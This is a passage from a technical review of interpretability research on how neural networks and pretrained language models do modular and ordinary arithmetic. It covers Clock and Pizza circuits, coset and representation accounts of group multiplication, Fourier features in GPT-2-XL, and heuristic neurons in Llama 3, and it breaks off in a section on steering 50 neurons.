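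Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points for all pairs (a, b) filled a disc, as midpoints do. If attention had already added the angles, the points would have been on the rim.

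They also proved that one should expect a disc. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves share a phase within each neuron, the group encodes only the midpoint. If the phases are independent, the group encodes both angles separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus only in networks that feed the two embeddings into the MLP side by side instead of adding them.

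This is strong evidence against a Clock in which attention finishes the multiplication before the MLP begins. It is weaker evidence against the account of Nanda and colleagues, in which the MLP does much of the multiplication. The two networks also still differ in gradient symmetricity, so they respond differently to their inputs even though their neurons receive signals of the same shape.

### Permutations, matrices and cosets

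The integers modulo n form a group under addition. A group is a set with an operation that is associative, has an identity element and can always be undone. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm for every finite group, based on representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for a combined with b. The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

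Their main test was S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means performing one rearrangement after the other. They trained a network with one hidden layer and found traces of two representations in its logits. One assigns +1 or −1 to each rearrangement, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the logits' variance. Keeping only the part they explained reduced the loss by 70%, while removing it made the network worse than guessing. The evidence for matrix multiplication was weaker. In the neurons devoted to the 4 × 4 representation, the matrix product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, although it was the only part that affected the answers.

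Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They explain their results using subgroups (smaller groups inside a group) and cosets (shifted copies of a subgroup). In addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and {1, 4} and {2, 5} are its other cosets. In S₅, the rearrangements that put object 5 in position 1 form a coset.

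A neuron can test for this coset without multiplying any matrices. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 5 to position j, and the second moves the object in position i to position 1. Object 5 ends up in position 1 exactly when i = j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for i = 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5. The inputs cancel only when i = j, so if the neuron fires, object 5 is not in position 1. A neuron with the signs reversed fires when this total is negative. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, identify the combined rearrangement.

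Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of permutations of six objects. More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron detect a nonzero total of either sign, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

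Both research teams agree that the weights concentrate on a few representations and that the logits follow the traces, but they disagree about whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign that it does, except in the +1 and −1 case. They showed that the same trace pattern arises if the network instead counts how many cosets the right answer and a candidate share.

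Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts describe single neurons correctly but do not explain how the neurons work together. The 4 × 4 matrices that represent S₅ shuffle a fixed set of five evenly spaced vectors. Wu and colleagues found neurons whose weights come from pairs of these vectors, and a complete circuit contains all 25 pairs. Each of these neurons uses a single representation and is constant on cosets.

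To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that reads a network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing. The program based on their own account guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, and it took about a third as long as checking every input. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an account, because the translation into a proof may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way, and the results pointed in the same direction as the original ones, so the interventions do little to confirm the coset account.

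### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, applied cosets to modular addition. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a calculation modulo 91 into separate calculations modulo 7 and 13. If a sum has residue 3 modulo 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also has residue 10 modulo 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10.

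A cosine wave can pick out a coset, which here is a set of evenly spaced numbers. With modulus 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at every multiple of 6, and these multiples form an exact coset. Because 67 is prime, modulus 67 has no such cosets, but a cosine of frequency 11 still repeats about every 6.09 numbers. Its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers at which a wave has nearly the same value an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and the network chooses the number that belongs to all of them. Clocks and Pizzas would be two ways of doing this.

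The scheme needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. Each tenfold increase in the modulus adds about two more.

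They tested the account on MLPs and on transformers with constant and ordinary attention, each with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theorem suggests. First-layer neurons were close to a single wave in a plus a single wave in b, and in most settings replacing them with such waves did not lower accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. With modulus 66, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one, and the exact theorem would need more.

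The preference for exact cosets is the most informative result, because a network that only needed a few waves would not obviously develop it. The claim that every neuron responds to an approximate coset is less informative. It follows almost automatically once the neurons are waves, because any wave of one frequency is positive on a set of numbers that meets the definition of an approximate coset.

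### How neurons combine and which frequency wins

He and colleagues, whose network without attention appeared in the previous section, explain how many inaccurate neurons add up to a reliable answer. They also found that the output phase is twice the input phase. If a neuron squares its input, its contribution to the logit for c is then proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

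Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel when the neurons of one frequency have evenly spread phases. He et al. compare this to a majority vote among biased voters. The cancellation is close to the integral of Yip et al., which also depends on doubled phases spread around the circle.

Two growth rates describe the competition between frequencies within a neuron. Let α and β be the sizes of a given frequency in a neuron's input and output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ, where ψ is the output phase. D measures how far the two phases are from the doubled relation. With modulus p, the sizes change early in training at the rates

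dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D.

As either size grows, the other grows faster, and training also pushes D towards zero, where cos D is largest. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron, so its frequency could in principle be predicted from its initial weights. The derivation assumes very small initial weights, squared activations and training on all pairs, but He and colleagues saw similar behaviour with ReLU neurons.

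He and colleagues also found that a network with a fixed number of neurons gives the right answer its largest lead over the wrong ones when the neurons cover all frequencies with evenly spread phases. This makes it harder to explain why the original transformer used five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer MLPs switch from about n/2 frequencies to a few when they receive trainable embeddings or extra layers, but they do not know why.

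### What carries over from one network to another

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that similar training leads to similar networks. In the strong version, the networks develop the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they share general principles but differ in the details. Their results support only the weak version, since the number and choice of representations both varied across 50 networks trained on S₅ with different random seeds.

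Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings by their test, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others had lines or more complicated curves. Their strict test requires each of the four main directions in the embeddings to be almost a pure wave. A network with several equally strong frequencies could fail it because the method for finding those directions would mix the waves. This may be why McCracken and colleagues found waves so widely when they looked at single neurons.

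Toy models trained on modular addition resemble each other more in broad features than in details. A new network will most likely have neurons that respond to periodic functions of its inputs, and the modulus roughly predicts how many frequencies it will use. Which frequencies it uses depends on its random starting weights, and how it combines them depends on details such as width and attention. Pretrained language models differ from these networks in their training data, their depth and the kind of addition they perform, so researchers have to look for each of these features in them directly.

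## Addition in GPT-2-XL and the source of periods 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for periodic features in GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019 with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They found features that vary periodically with the number, as in the toy models, but with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which suit decimal notation. Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, also requires the model to work out the size of the answer, because knowing that 15 + 93 ends in 8 leaves 8, 98, 108, 118 and many other candidates. GPT-2-XL seemed to work out the size largely in different components from those that found the last digit.

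The model's tokeniser has a single token for every whole number up to 520, so Zhou and colleagues used numbers up to 260 to ensure that every sum fits in one token. They wrote about 34,000 questions, roughly one for each pair of numbers, in five wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93". Before studying the model, they fine-tuned it on 80% of these questions. It then correctly answered 99.74% of the 3,420 questions kept for the final test.

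### From a rough size to an exact sum

Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens to every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was seldom the exact sum but was often within 10 of it, and later layers corrected the error. They contrasted this with factual recall, where other researchers had found a single MLP that maps a country to its capital. A model that looked up its sums would be expected to jump to the answer similarly.

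Zhou and colleagues then applied the unembedding to the output of each attention module and each MLP separately, to see which numbers' logits each one raises. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers. The attention module in layer 40 raises the logits of numbers with the same residues as 108 modulo 5 and 10, and the MLP in layer 45 does the same modulo 10. Most MLPs also raise the logits of numbers near 108. They call favouring numbers near the answer "approximation" and favouring numbers with the correct residue "classification".

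The two subtasks look different in the Fourier domain. Over the numbers from 0 to 520, the k-th wave has period 520/k. Zhou and colleagues call a wave high-frequency if k is at least 50, which means its period is at most 10.4. In the last layers, averaged over all test questions, the prominent high-frequency waves in both the attention modules and the MLPs have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLPs also have strong low-frequency waves. The period 2.5 does not correspond to a residue of its own. A wave with this period peaks twice in every five numbers, and adding it to the period-5 wave makes that wave's peaks sharper.

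A simplified calculation shows why the model needs both long and short waves. Suppose five waves of equal weight all peak at 108. The table gives their values at 108 and at three wrong answers.

| Period | 108 | 107 | 110 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 520 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
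| Sum | 5 | 0.31 | 1.81 | 4.99 |

The four short waves rule out 107 and 110 but do not distinguish 108 from 118. The long wave separates those two by only 0.007, so a model would have to give it a large weight or use other long waves too. GPT-2-XL weights the waves unequally, and the five largest waves in its final logits were enough to put 108 first.

The long waves only need to peak near the correct sum. Zhou and colleagues checked this by keeping only one wave in the outputs of all the modules. With the period-2 wave alone, the model got the parity of the sum right in 99.59% of cases. With the period-520 wave alone, it gave the exact sum less than 4% of the time, but its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one. Placing the peak of the period-520 wave exactly means choosing among 520 classes, compared with two for parity.

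Later work casts some doubt on the idea that the answer starts out rough and then improves. The sine-wave probes in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* also recovered sums accurately from fairly early layers of newer models that had not been fine-tuned. The logit lens detects a number only if it is already in the form the last layer uses. Part of the apparent refinement in GPT-2-XL may therefore be a change of format, although nobody seems to have run these probes on the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

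### Removing high or low frequencies

To test whether GPT-2-XL uses the waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The waves are patterns over the number logits, not over the entries of a module's output vector, so the filter has to work backwards from the logits. Given an output x, it finds the closest vector y whose logits contain none of the unwanted waves:

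minimise ‖x − y‖² subject to BFWy = 0.

Here W is the unembedding, F is the Fourier transform and B selects the waves to remove. The solution is a projection that removes from x every direction that contributes to those waves and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou and colleagues filtered the attention modules, the MLPs or both throughout the model, and measured accuracy on the test questions. The unfiltered model scored 99.7%.

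| Modules filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs matter more for the low frequencies, and attention matters more for the high ones. The number of directions removed cannot explain this. By the definitions above, removing the high frequencies takes out up to 421 directions and removing the low ones takes out 98, yet removing the high frequencies from the MLPs does much less damage.

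Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, including 50 and 100, so their last digit was still correct. Without high frequencies in attention, every error was smaller than 6, so the answers were about the right size but had the wrong last digit. Random damage to the model would probably not produce two such clear patterns.

However, this division of labour is not strict. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when attention is intact, but by 51 points when they have already been removed from attention. Removing low frequencies from attention has almost no effect by itself, but lowers accuracy by 30 points when they have already been removed from the MLPs. Each kind of module can partly compensate for the other, which filtering one at a time does not reveal. The first version of the paper attributed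 approximation to the MLPs alone, while the published version adds that attention contributes to it.

### Controls without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same questions, with ten times as many passes over the data. It reached 94.4% accuracy, making about twenty times as many errors as the pretrained model. This network had learned to approximate very precisely but not to classify. Neither its number embeddings nor its module outputs had prominent high-frequency waves. Its wrong answers were never off by more than 2, and a single MLP, in layer 40, determined the prediction.

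The pretrained model's embeddings, by contrast, already contain strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test how much these embeddings matter, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, from scratch on the addition questions. It reached only 54% accuracy. They then copied in the pretrained version's token embeddings, froze them, and trained the other weights from a random start. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs, and the network learned much faster. Waves with the same periods now also appeared in the outputs of most layers. So when the embeddings already contain the waves, the other layers can learn to use them from training on addition alone.

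It is less certain that the waves caused the improvement. The experiment transplanted the whole embedding, and a cluster analysis in the same paper found that pretrained embeddings also group numbers by size. A network without pretrained embeddings has to learn the order of 521 unrelated tokens from the sums alone. Filtering the high-frequency waves out of the embeddings would have separated the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not report doing so.

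### Does the mechanism exist without fine-tuning?

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL for 50 passes through the training questions before analyzing it, which may have shaped the mechanism they found. To partly address this, they also examined two models they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J (six billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Both could do the sums when the prompt contained four worked examples, and the outputs of their last 15 layers had waves with the same periods as those in GPT-2-XL. But Zhou and colleagues did not filter the waves out of these two models, so their causal evidence covers only the fine-tuned one. Other researchers have since described GPT-J's representation of numbers as a helix, and Nikankin and colleagues have argued that Fourier features are only part of how such models add.

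Some causal evidence comes from Llama 3 1B without fine-tuning. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a wave-based probe to identify numbers from the model's embeddings. It failed only on the tokens 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern of the others, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is consistent with the model using the pattern, but the experiment changed only four tokens and most of the errors remained.

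The best counterexample comes from the same paper. In OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, the number embeddings barely show the waves, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions of numbers below 500 wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require strong waves in the embeddings. Later layers could still create the waves, but Kadlčík and colleagues did not test this. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that eight models from three families, including OLMo 2, share the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. However, it left out models with more than 30 billion weights, so it presumably did not cover OLMo 2 32B.

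### Errors in multiples of ten

Zhou and colleagues could not inspect the internals of closed models, so they examined the models' wrong answers to the addition questions. All of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM 2. For the open models GPT-J and Phi-2, the shares were 93% and 73%. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the closed models also depend on Fourier features.

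I would not put much weight on this pattern as evidence for waves, because

 many ways of adding would produce it. Someone who adds column by column and forgets a carry also ends up wrong by exactly 10 or 100.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found similar errors in Llama 3 8B and took them as a sign that the model handles each digit separately. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. GPT-4o showed a similar trend on sums of twenty numbers.

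Levy and Geva supported this with probes that place each digit on its own circle of ten points. In Llama 3 8B, these probes recovered every digit of an unseen number correctly 91% of the time, while a probe that put whole numbers on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. They also intervened on the circles, for example by turning the tens circle halfway round, which should add 5 to the tens digit, modulo 10, and change 375 to 325. The model's output changed to exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Random replacement would produce the intended number 0.1% of the time, so the circles have some causal role, but the model evidently has other sources of information about the number.

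The two accounts largely agree about the last digit, since its circle is a wave of period 10. They differ about the tens digit. Its circle is a stepped version of a wave of period 100, so it stays the same from 370 to 379 and then jumps. The low-frequency waves of Zhou and colleagues change smoothly and give only a rough size. A model with a slightly imprecise representation of size should confuse 833 with 823 or 843 far more often than with 633, so errors in the hundreds digit alone fit separate digits better. But filtering the low frequencies out of GPT-2-XL also produced errors of 100, and we cannot tell which account is right from the pattern of errors without examining the model's internals.

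### Periods in other architectures and in raw text

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues later investigated where the periods come from. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and non-transformers such as Mamba and xLSTM. GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign each word one fixed vector, produce the same spikes. So does a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Such a count would have these periods if, for example, people write round numbers more often than others.

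The digit-sum example in the first section, where a spike did not make the last digit readable, belongs to a family of cases that Fu and colleagues constructed. Represent each number n below 1,000 by a single value,

e(n) = A × (n mod 10) + B × ⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n without its last digit. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 36 becomes 30.09 and 996 becomes 32.97. All numbers that end in 6 lie between 30 and 33, and those that end in 7 start at 35, so nine cut-off points separate the ten last digits perfectly. With A = 5 and B = 50, 36 becomes 180, 37 becomes 185 and 46 becomes 230. The values are now in counting order, with the last digits taking turns along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, and a long stretch contains every last digit about equally often. It therefore gets at most 10.9% right, when guessing would give 10%. Yet the spike at period 10 is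 equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on A.

Similarly, in the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, the average embedding differed strongly from one last digit to the next, but the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped. The LSTM had a larger spike than the transformer but scored about a hundred times lower on a standard measure of how well the best single direction separates groups.

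Fu and colleagues list the GPT-2-XL paper among those that inferred too much from spikes in the embeddings' spectrum, but the inference holds up for GPT-2-XL. On their 100-point scale, linear probes on its embeddings score 99.8 for residues modulo 2, 98.4 modulo 5 and 99.4 modulo 10, and the filtering experiments did not depend on that spectrum. Residues for other moduli are harder to read, but less so in larger models. Probes modulo 7 stay near chance in most of the models tested and reach 84.4 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

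### What makes residues readable

Fu and colleagues trained a series of transformers with about 300 million weights on ten billion tokens of web text, changing one aspect of the data at a time. The spikes survived every change. The probe scores for the last digit did not:

| Change to the training data | Probe score modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
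| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The last row separates the two properties most clearly. If every number in the text is drawn at random, its context carries no information about it, but round numbers remain as common as before. That is enough to produce a spike but not to make residues readable. The model given only one number at a time could still learn from the surrounding words and scored 45.0. The model with swapped numbers could learn only from how numbers follow one another and scored 28.8. Both sources evidently help, and a longer context provides more of each.

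*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of how such co-occurrence could produce waves. If the chance that two words appear together depends only on how far apart they are in some ordering, as it might for months, the table of co-occurrences has the same form as a convolution. Its main directions are then Fourier waves, which also appear in embeddings learned from the table. If numbers that differ by a multiple of ten tended to appear together, this would favor waves with period 10 and its fractions. The theory cannot fully explain the spikes, since they persist when the numbers are drawn at random, but it could help explain why residues become readable.

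Readable residues also seem to matter for learning to add. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one trained on normal text and the one trained on random numbers. Both started with spikes, but the model trained on normal text learned much faster. Its training data also used numbers meaningfully, which the random data did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the residues.

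The scores also depend on the architecture and the optimiser (the rule that turns training errors into changes to the weights). With the optimiser AdamW, the transformer scored 72.1 for the last digit, and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 69.7 and 80.1. With the newer optimiser Muon, the scores were 85.4, 77.8 and 76.7, so neither optimiser was better for all three architectures. The LSTM stayed near chance with either 4 or 12 layers. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised its score from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for parity. The LSTM's failure therefore had more to do with how information passes between layers than with recurrence itself.

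### Periods learned from addition alone

Training on addition alone can also produce these periods. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, and the result depended on how the tokeniser split the numbers. In sums of up to nine digits, each token held three digits, so the network had to add modulo 1,000 within each token. For example, 412,700 + 150,600 is 563,300, so the network must get 300 from 700 + 600 in the last token. With both optimisers, the networks developed sharp spikes, and probes modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

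When every number and every sum fitted in a single token, the probes stayed near chance. The spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and one of the two networks trained with AdamW never generalised. Sums in this version of the task do not wrap around, so learning residues has no particular benefit. A further experiment with six-digit sums supports this explanation. Networks learned the periods with three-digit tokens but not with a tokeniser that kept most numbers whole.

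The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch had only single-token numbers, and under that condition addition gives little incentive to learn residues. Its lack of waves is therefore good evidence that this particular task does not produce them, but not good evidence that pretraining on text is the only way to get them.

The number base also matters. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 10 learned residues modulo 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 learned residues modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a residue modulo 10 or 15 into two smaller ones but cannot split a residue modulo 16. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence includes only one base whose residues cannot be split. The theorem alone also does not explain why the base-16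 network failed to learn whether a number is even, since the last digit shows this in base 16 too.

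## Heuristic neurons in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J

Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments covered only addition, in a GPT-2-XL model they had fine-tuned for it. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations in four pretrained models, without fine-tuning them, and traced the answers to individual MLP neurons. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. The bag is a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it.

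The four models were Llama 3 8B, the larger Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and no worked examples. Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to fit in a single token. Division ignored the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 was 11. The models' accuracy on these prompts varied widely:

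| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia and GPT-J score well on division mainly because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. GPT-J could add when Zhou and colleagues gave it four worked examples, so its low addition score here may partly reflect the lack of examples in the prompts.

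To find the circuits, Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This makes little difference for Llama 3 8B, but it discards 96% of Pythia's subtractions. The results for Pythia and GPT-J, the two weaker models, therefore describe how they succeed on a minority of prompts. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, and those for the other models are similar.

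### From a circuit to 200 neurons per layer

The circuit in Llama 3 8B has a faithfulness of 0.96 and contains all the MLPs but very few attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division. Multiplication needs 20 and still has the lowest faithfulness, 0.90.

The circuit uses the same three attention heads for all four operations. One copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. Nikankin and colleagues blocked earlier heads from moving information into the positions these three read from, and the circuit worked just as well. The three heads must therefore copy the two numbers before the model combines them.

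The first MLP adds some features to the model's representation of each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. Later neurons can use these features.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the MLPs from layer 16 onwards, where probes can read the answer. Only a few neurons in each layer had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept the top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the others with their average activations. Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons for each operation. On average, only 54% of the neurons that matter for at least one of two operations matter for both, so they analysed each operation separately.

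### Matching neurons to rules

For each of these neurons, they plotted how strongly it responded to every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had a pattern that a person could recognise. For example, a neuron that responds to sums in a certain range appears as a diagonal band. From such plots, they defined five types of rule:

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or answer within an interval | Differences from 150 to 180 |
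| Residue | A number or answer with a given residue | Products that are multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | Particular digits in particular places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Two equal numbers | *a* − *a*, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | A few unrelated answers, in division only | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic responds to a combination of both numbers, and its output vector raises the logits of suitable answers. The neuron for multiples of 13 is direct. When they applied the logit lens to its output vector, the ten top-ranked numbers were all multiples of 13, including 364, 585 and 936.

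An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers being combined, so it cannot determine the answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds during addition when the first number is at most 50. Its top-ranked numbers include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small first numbers. Nikankin and colleagues think the output vectors of such neurons often carry features that later layers use.

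An algorithm matches neurons to rules. For example, 4,216 subtraction prompts with numbers from 0 to 300 fit the rule that the difference lies between 150 and 180. The algorithm takes the 4,216 prompts to which a neuron responds most strongly and calculates what share of them fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, it labels the neuron with that rule. For direct heuristics, the algorithm first multiplies each response by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer.

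This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues could not identify a pattern in the rest. The 0.6 threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others, because a neuron whose activity was unrelated to a rule would score about as high as the share of prompts that fit the rule. That share is about 0.09 for subtraction prompts with an answer between 150 and 180, but about 0.5 for prompts with an even first number. The 91% therefore includes both close matches and fairly loose ones.

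A neuron can also have several labels. One addition neuron in layer 31 most strongly favours the ten numbers from 250 to 259. Its labels are sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300, and sums with a 5 in the tens place.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Several kinds of neuron respond to the prompt "226 − 68 =". One indirect heuristic neuron responds when the second number has a remainder between 5 and 25 modulo 50, and the remainder for 68 is 18. Two direct heuristic neurons respond to the answer, 158, one because it is between 150 and 180 and the other because it ends in 8. The prompt also fits broader rules, such as the first number being even.

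As a simplified example of how such rules can single out one answer, suppose four rules of the types above each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits them.

| Rule for the answer | 158 | 157 | 168 | 358 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has residue 2 modulo 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

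No single rule identifies 158, but it is the only number below 1,000 that fits all four. The rules overlap, so 158 still leads the other three answers if any one rule is missing. But without the range rule, 458 would tie with 158, because it fits the other three rules. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute different amounts, and a neuron may respond to only some of the prompts that fit its label.

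### Removing heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels with two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all neurons with a given label to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly before. These are the averages over all the rules for each operation:

| Operation | Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule | Accuracy on other prompts |
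|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit the rule, as expected if the labels describe what the neurons do. The difference was 30 points for addition but only 9 for multiplication. Accuracy also fell on other prompts, which suggests that the neurons have functions their labels don't describe.

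Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. They give two reasons why the drop is not larger. Some neurons respond to only part of the prompts that fit their rule, so removing them cannot affect the rest. Each prompt also depends on several types of rule, and the remaining types still support the correct answer.

If the second reason is right, removing several types at once should lower accuracy much more. In the second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues therefore started from a prompt instead of a rule. They listed the rules that the prompt's numbers and correct answer fit, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules, up to about 80 per layer in Llama 3 8B and 160 in Llama 3 70B. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the prompt. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons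 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

This is good evidence that the labels predict which neurons matter for a given prompt, especially since the comparison neurons were also heuristic neurons. It is weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm, because an algorithm could compute the answer without these neurons and then use them to raise the right logit. Removing them would then cause wrong answers too.

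### Steering the answer with 50 neurons

Removing neurons can only show that the model needs them. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to change the model's answer in a predictable way. They first used activation patching to find the 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B with the largest effect on addition. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while doing the same to 320 random neurons made no difference.

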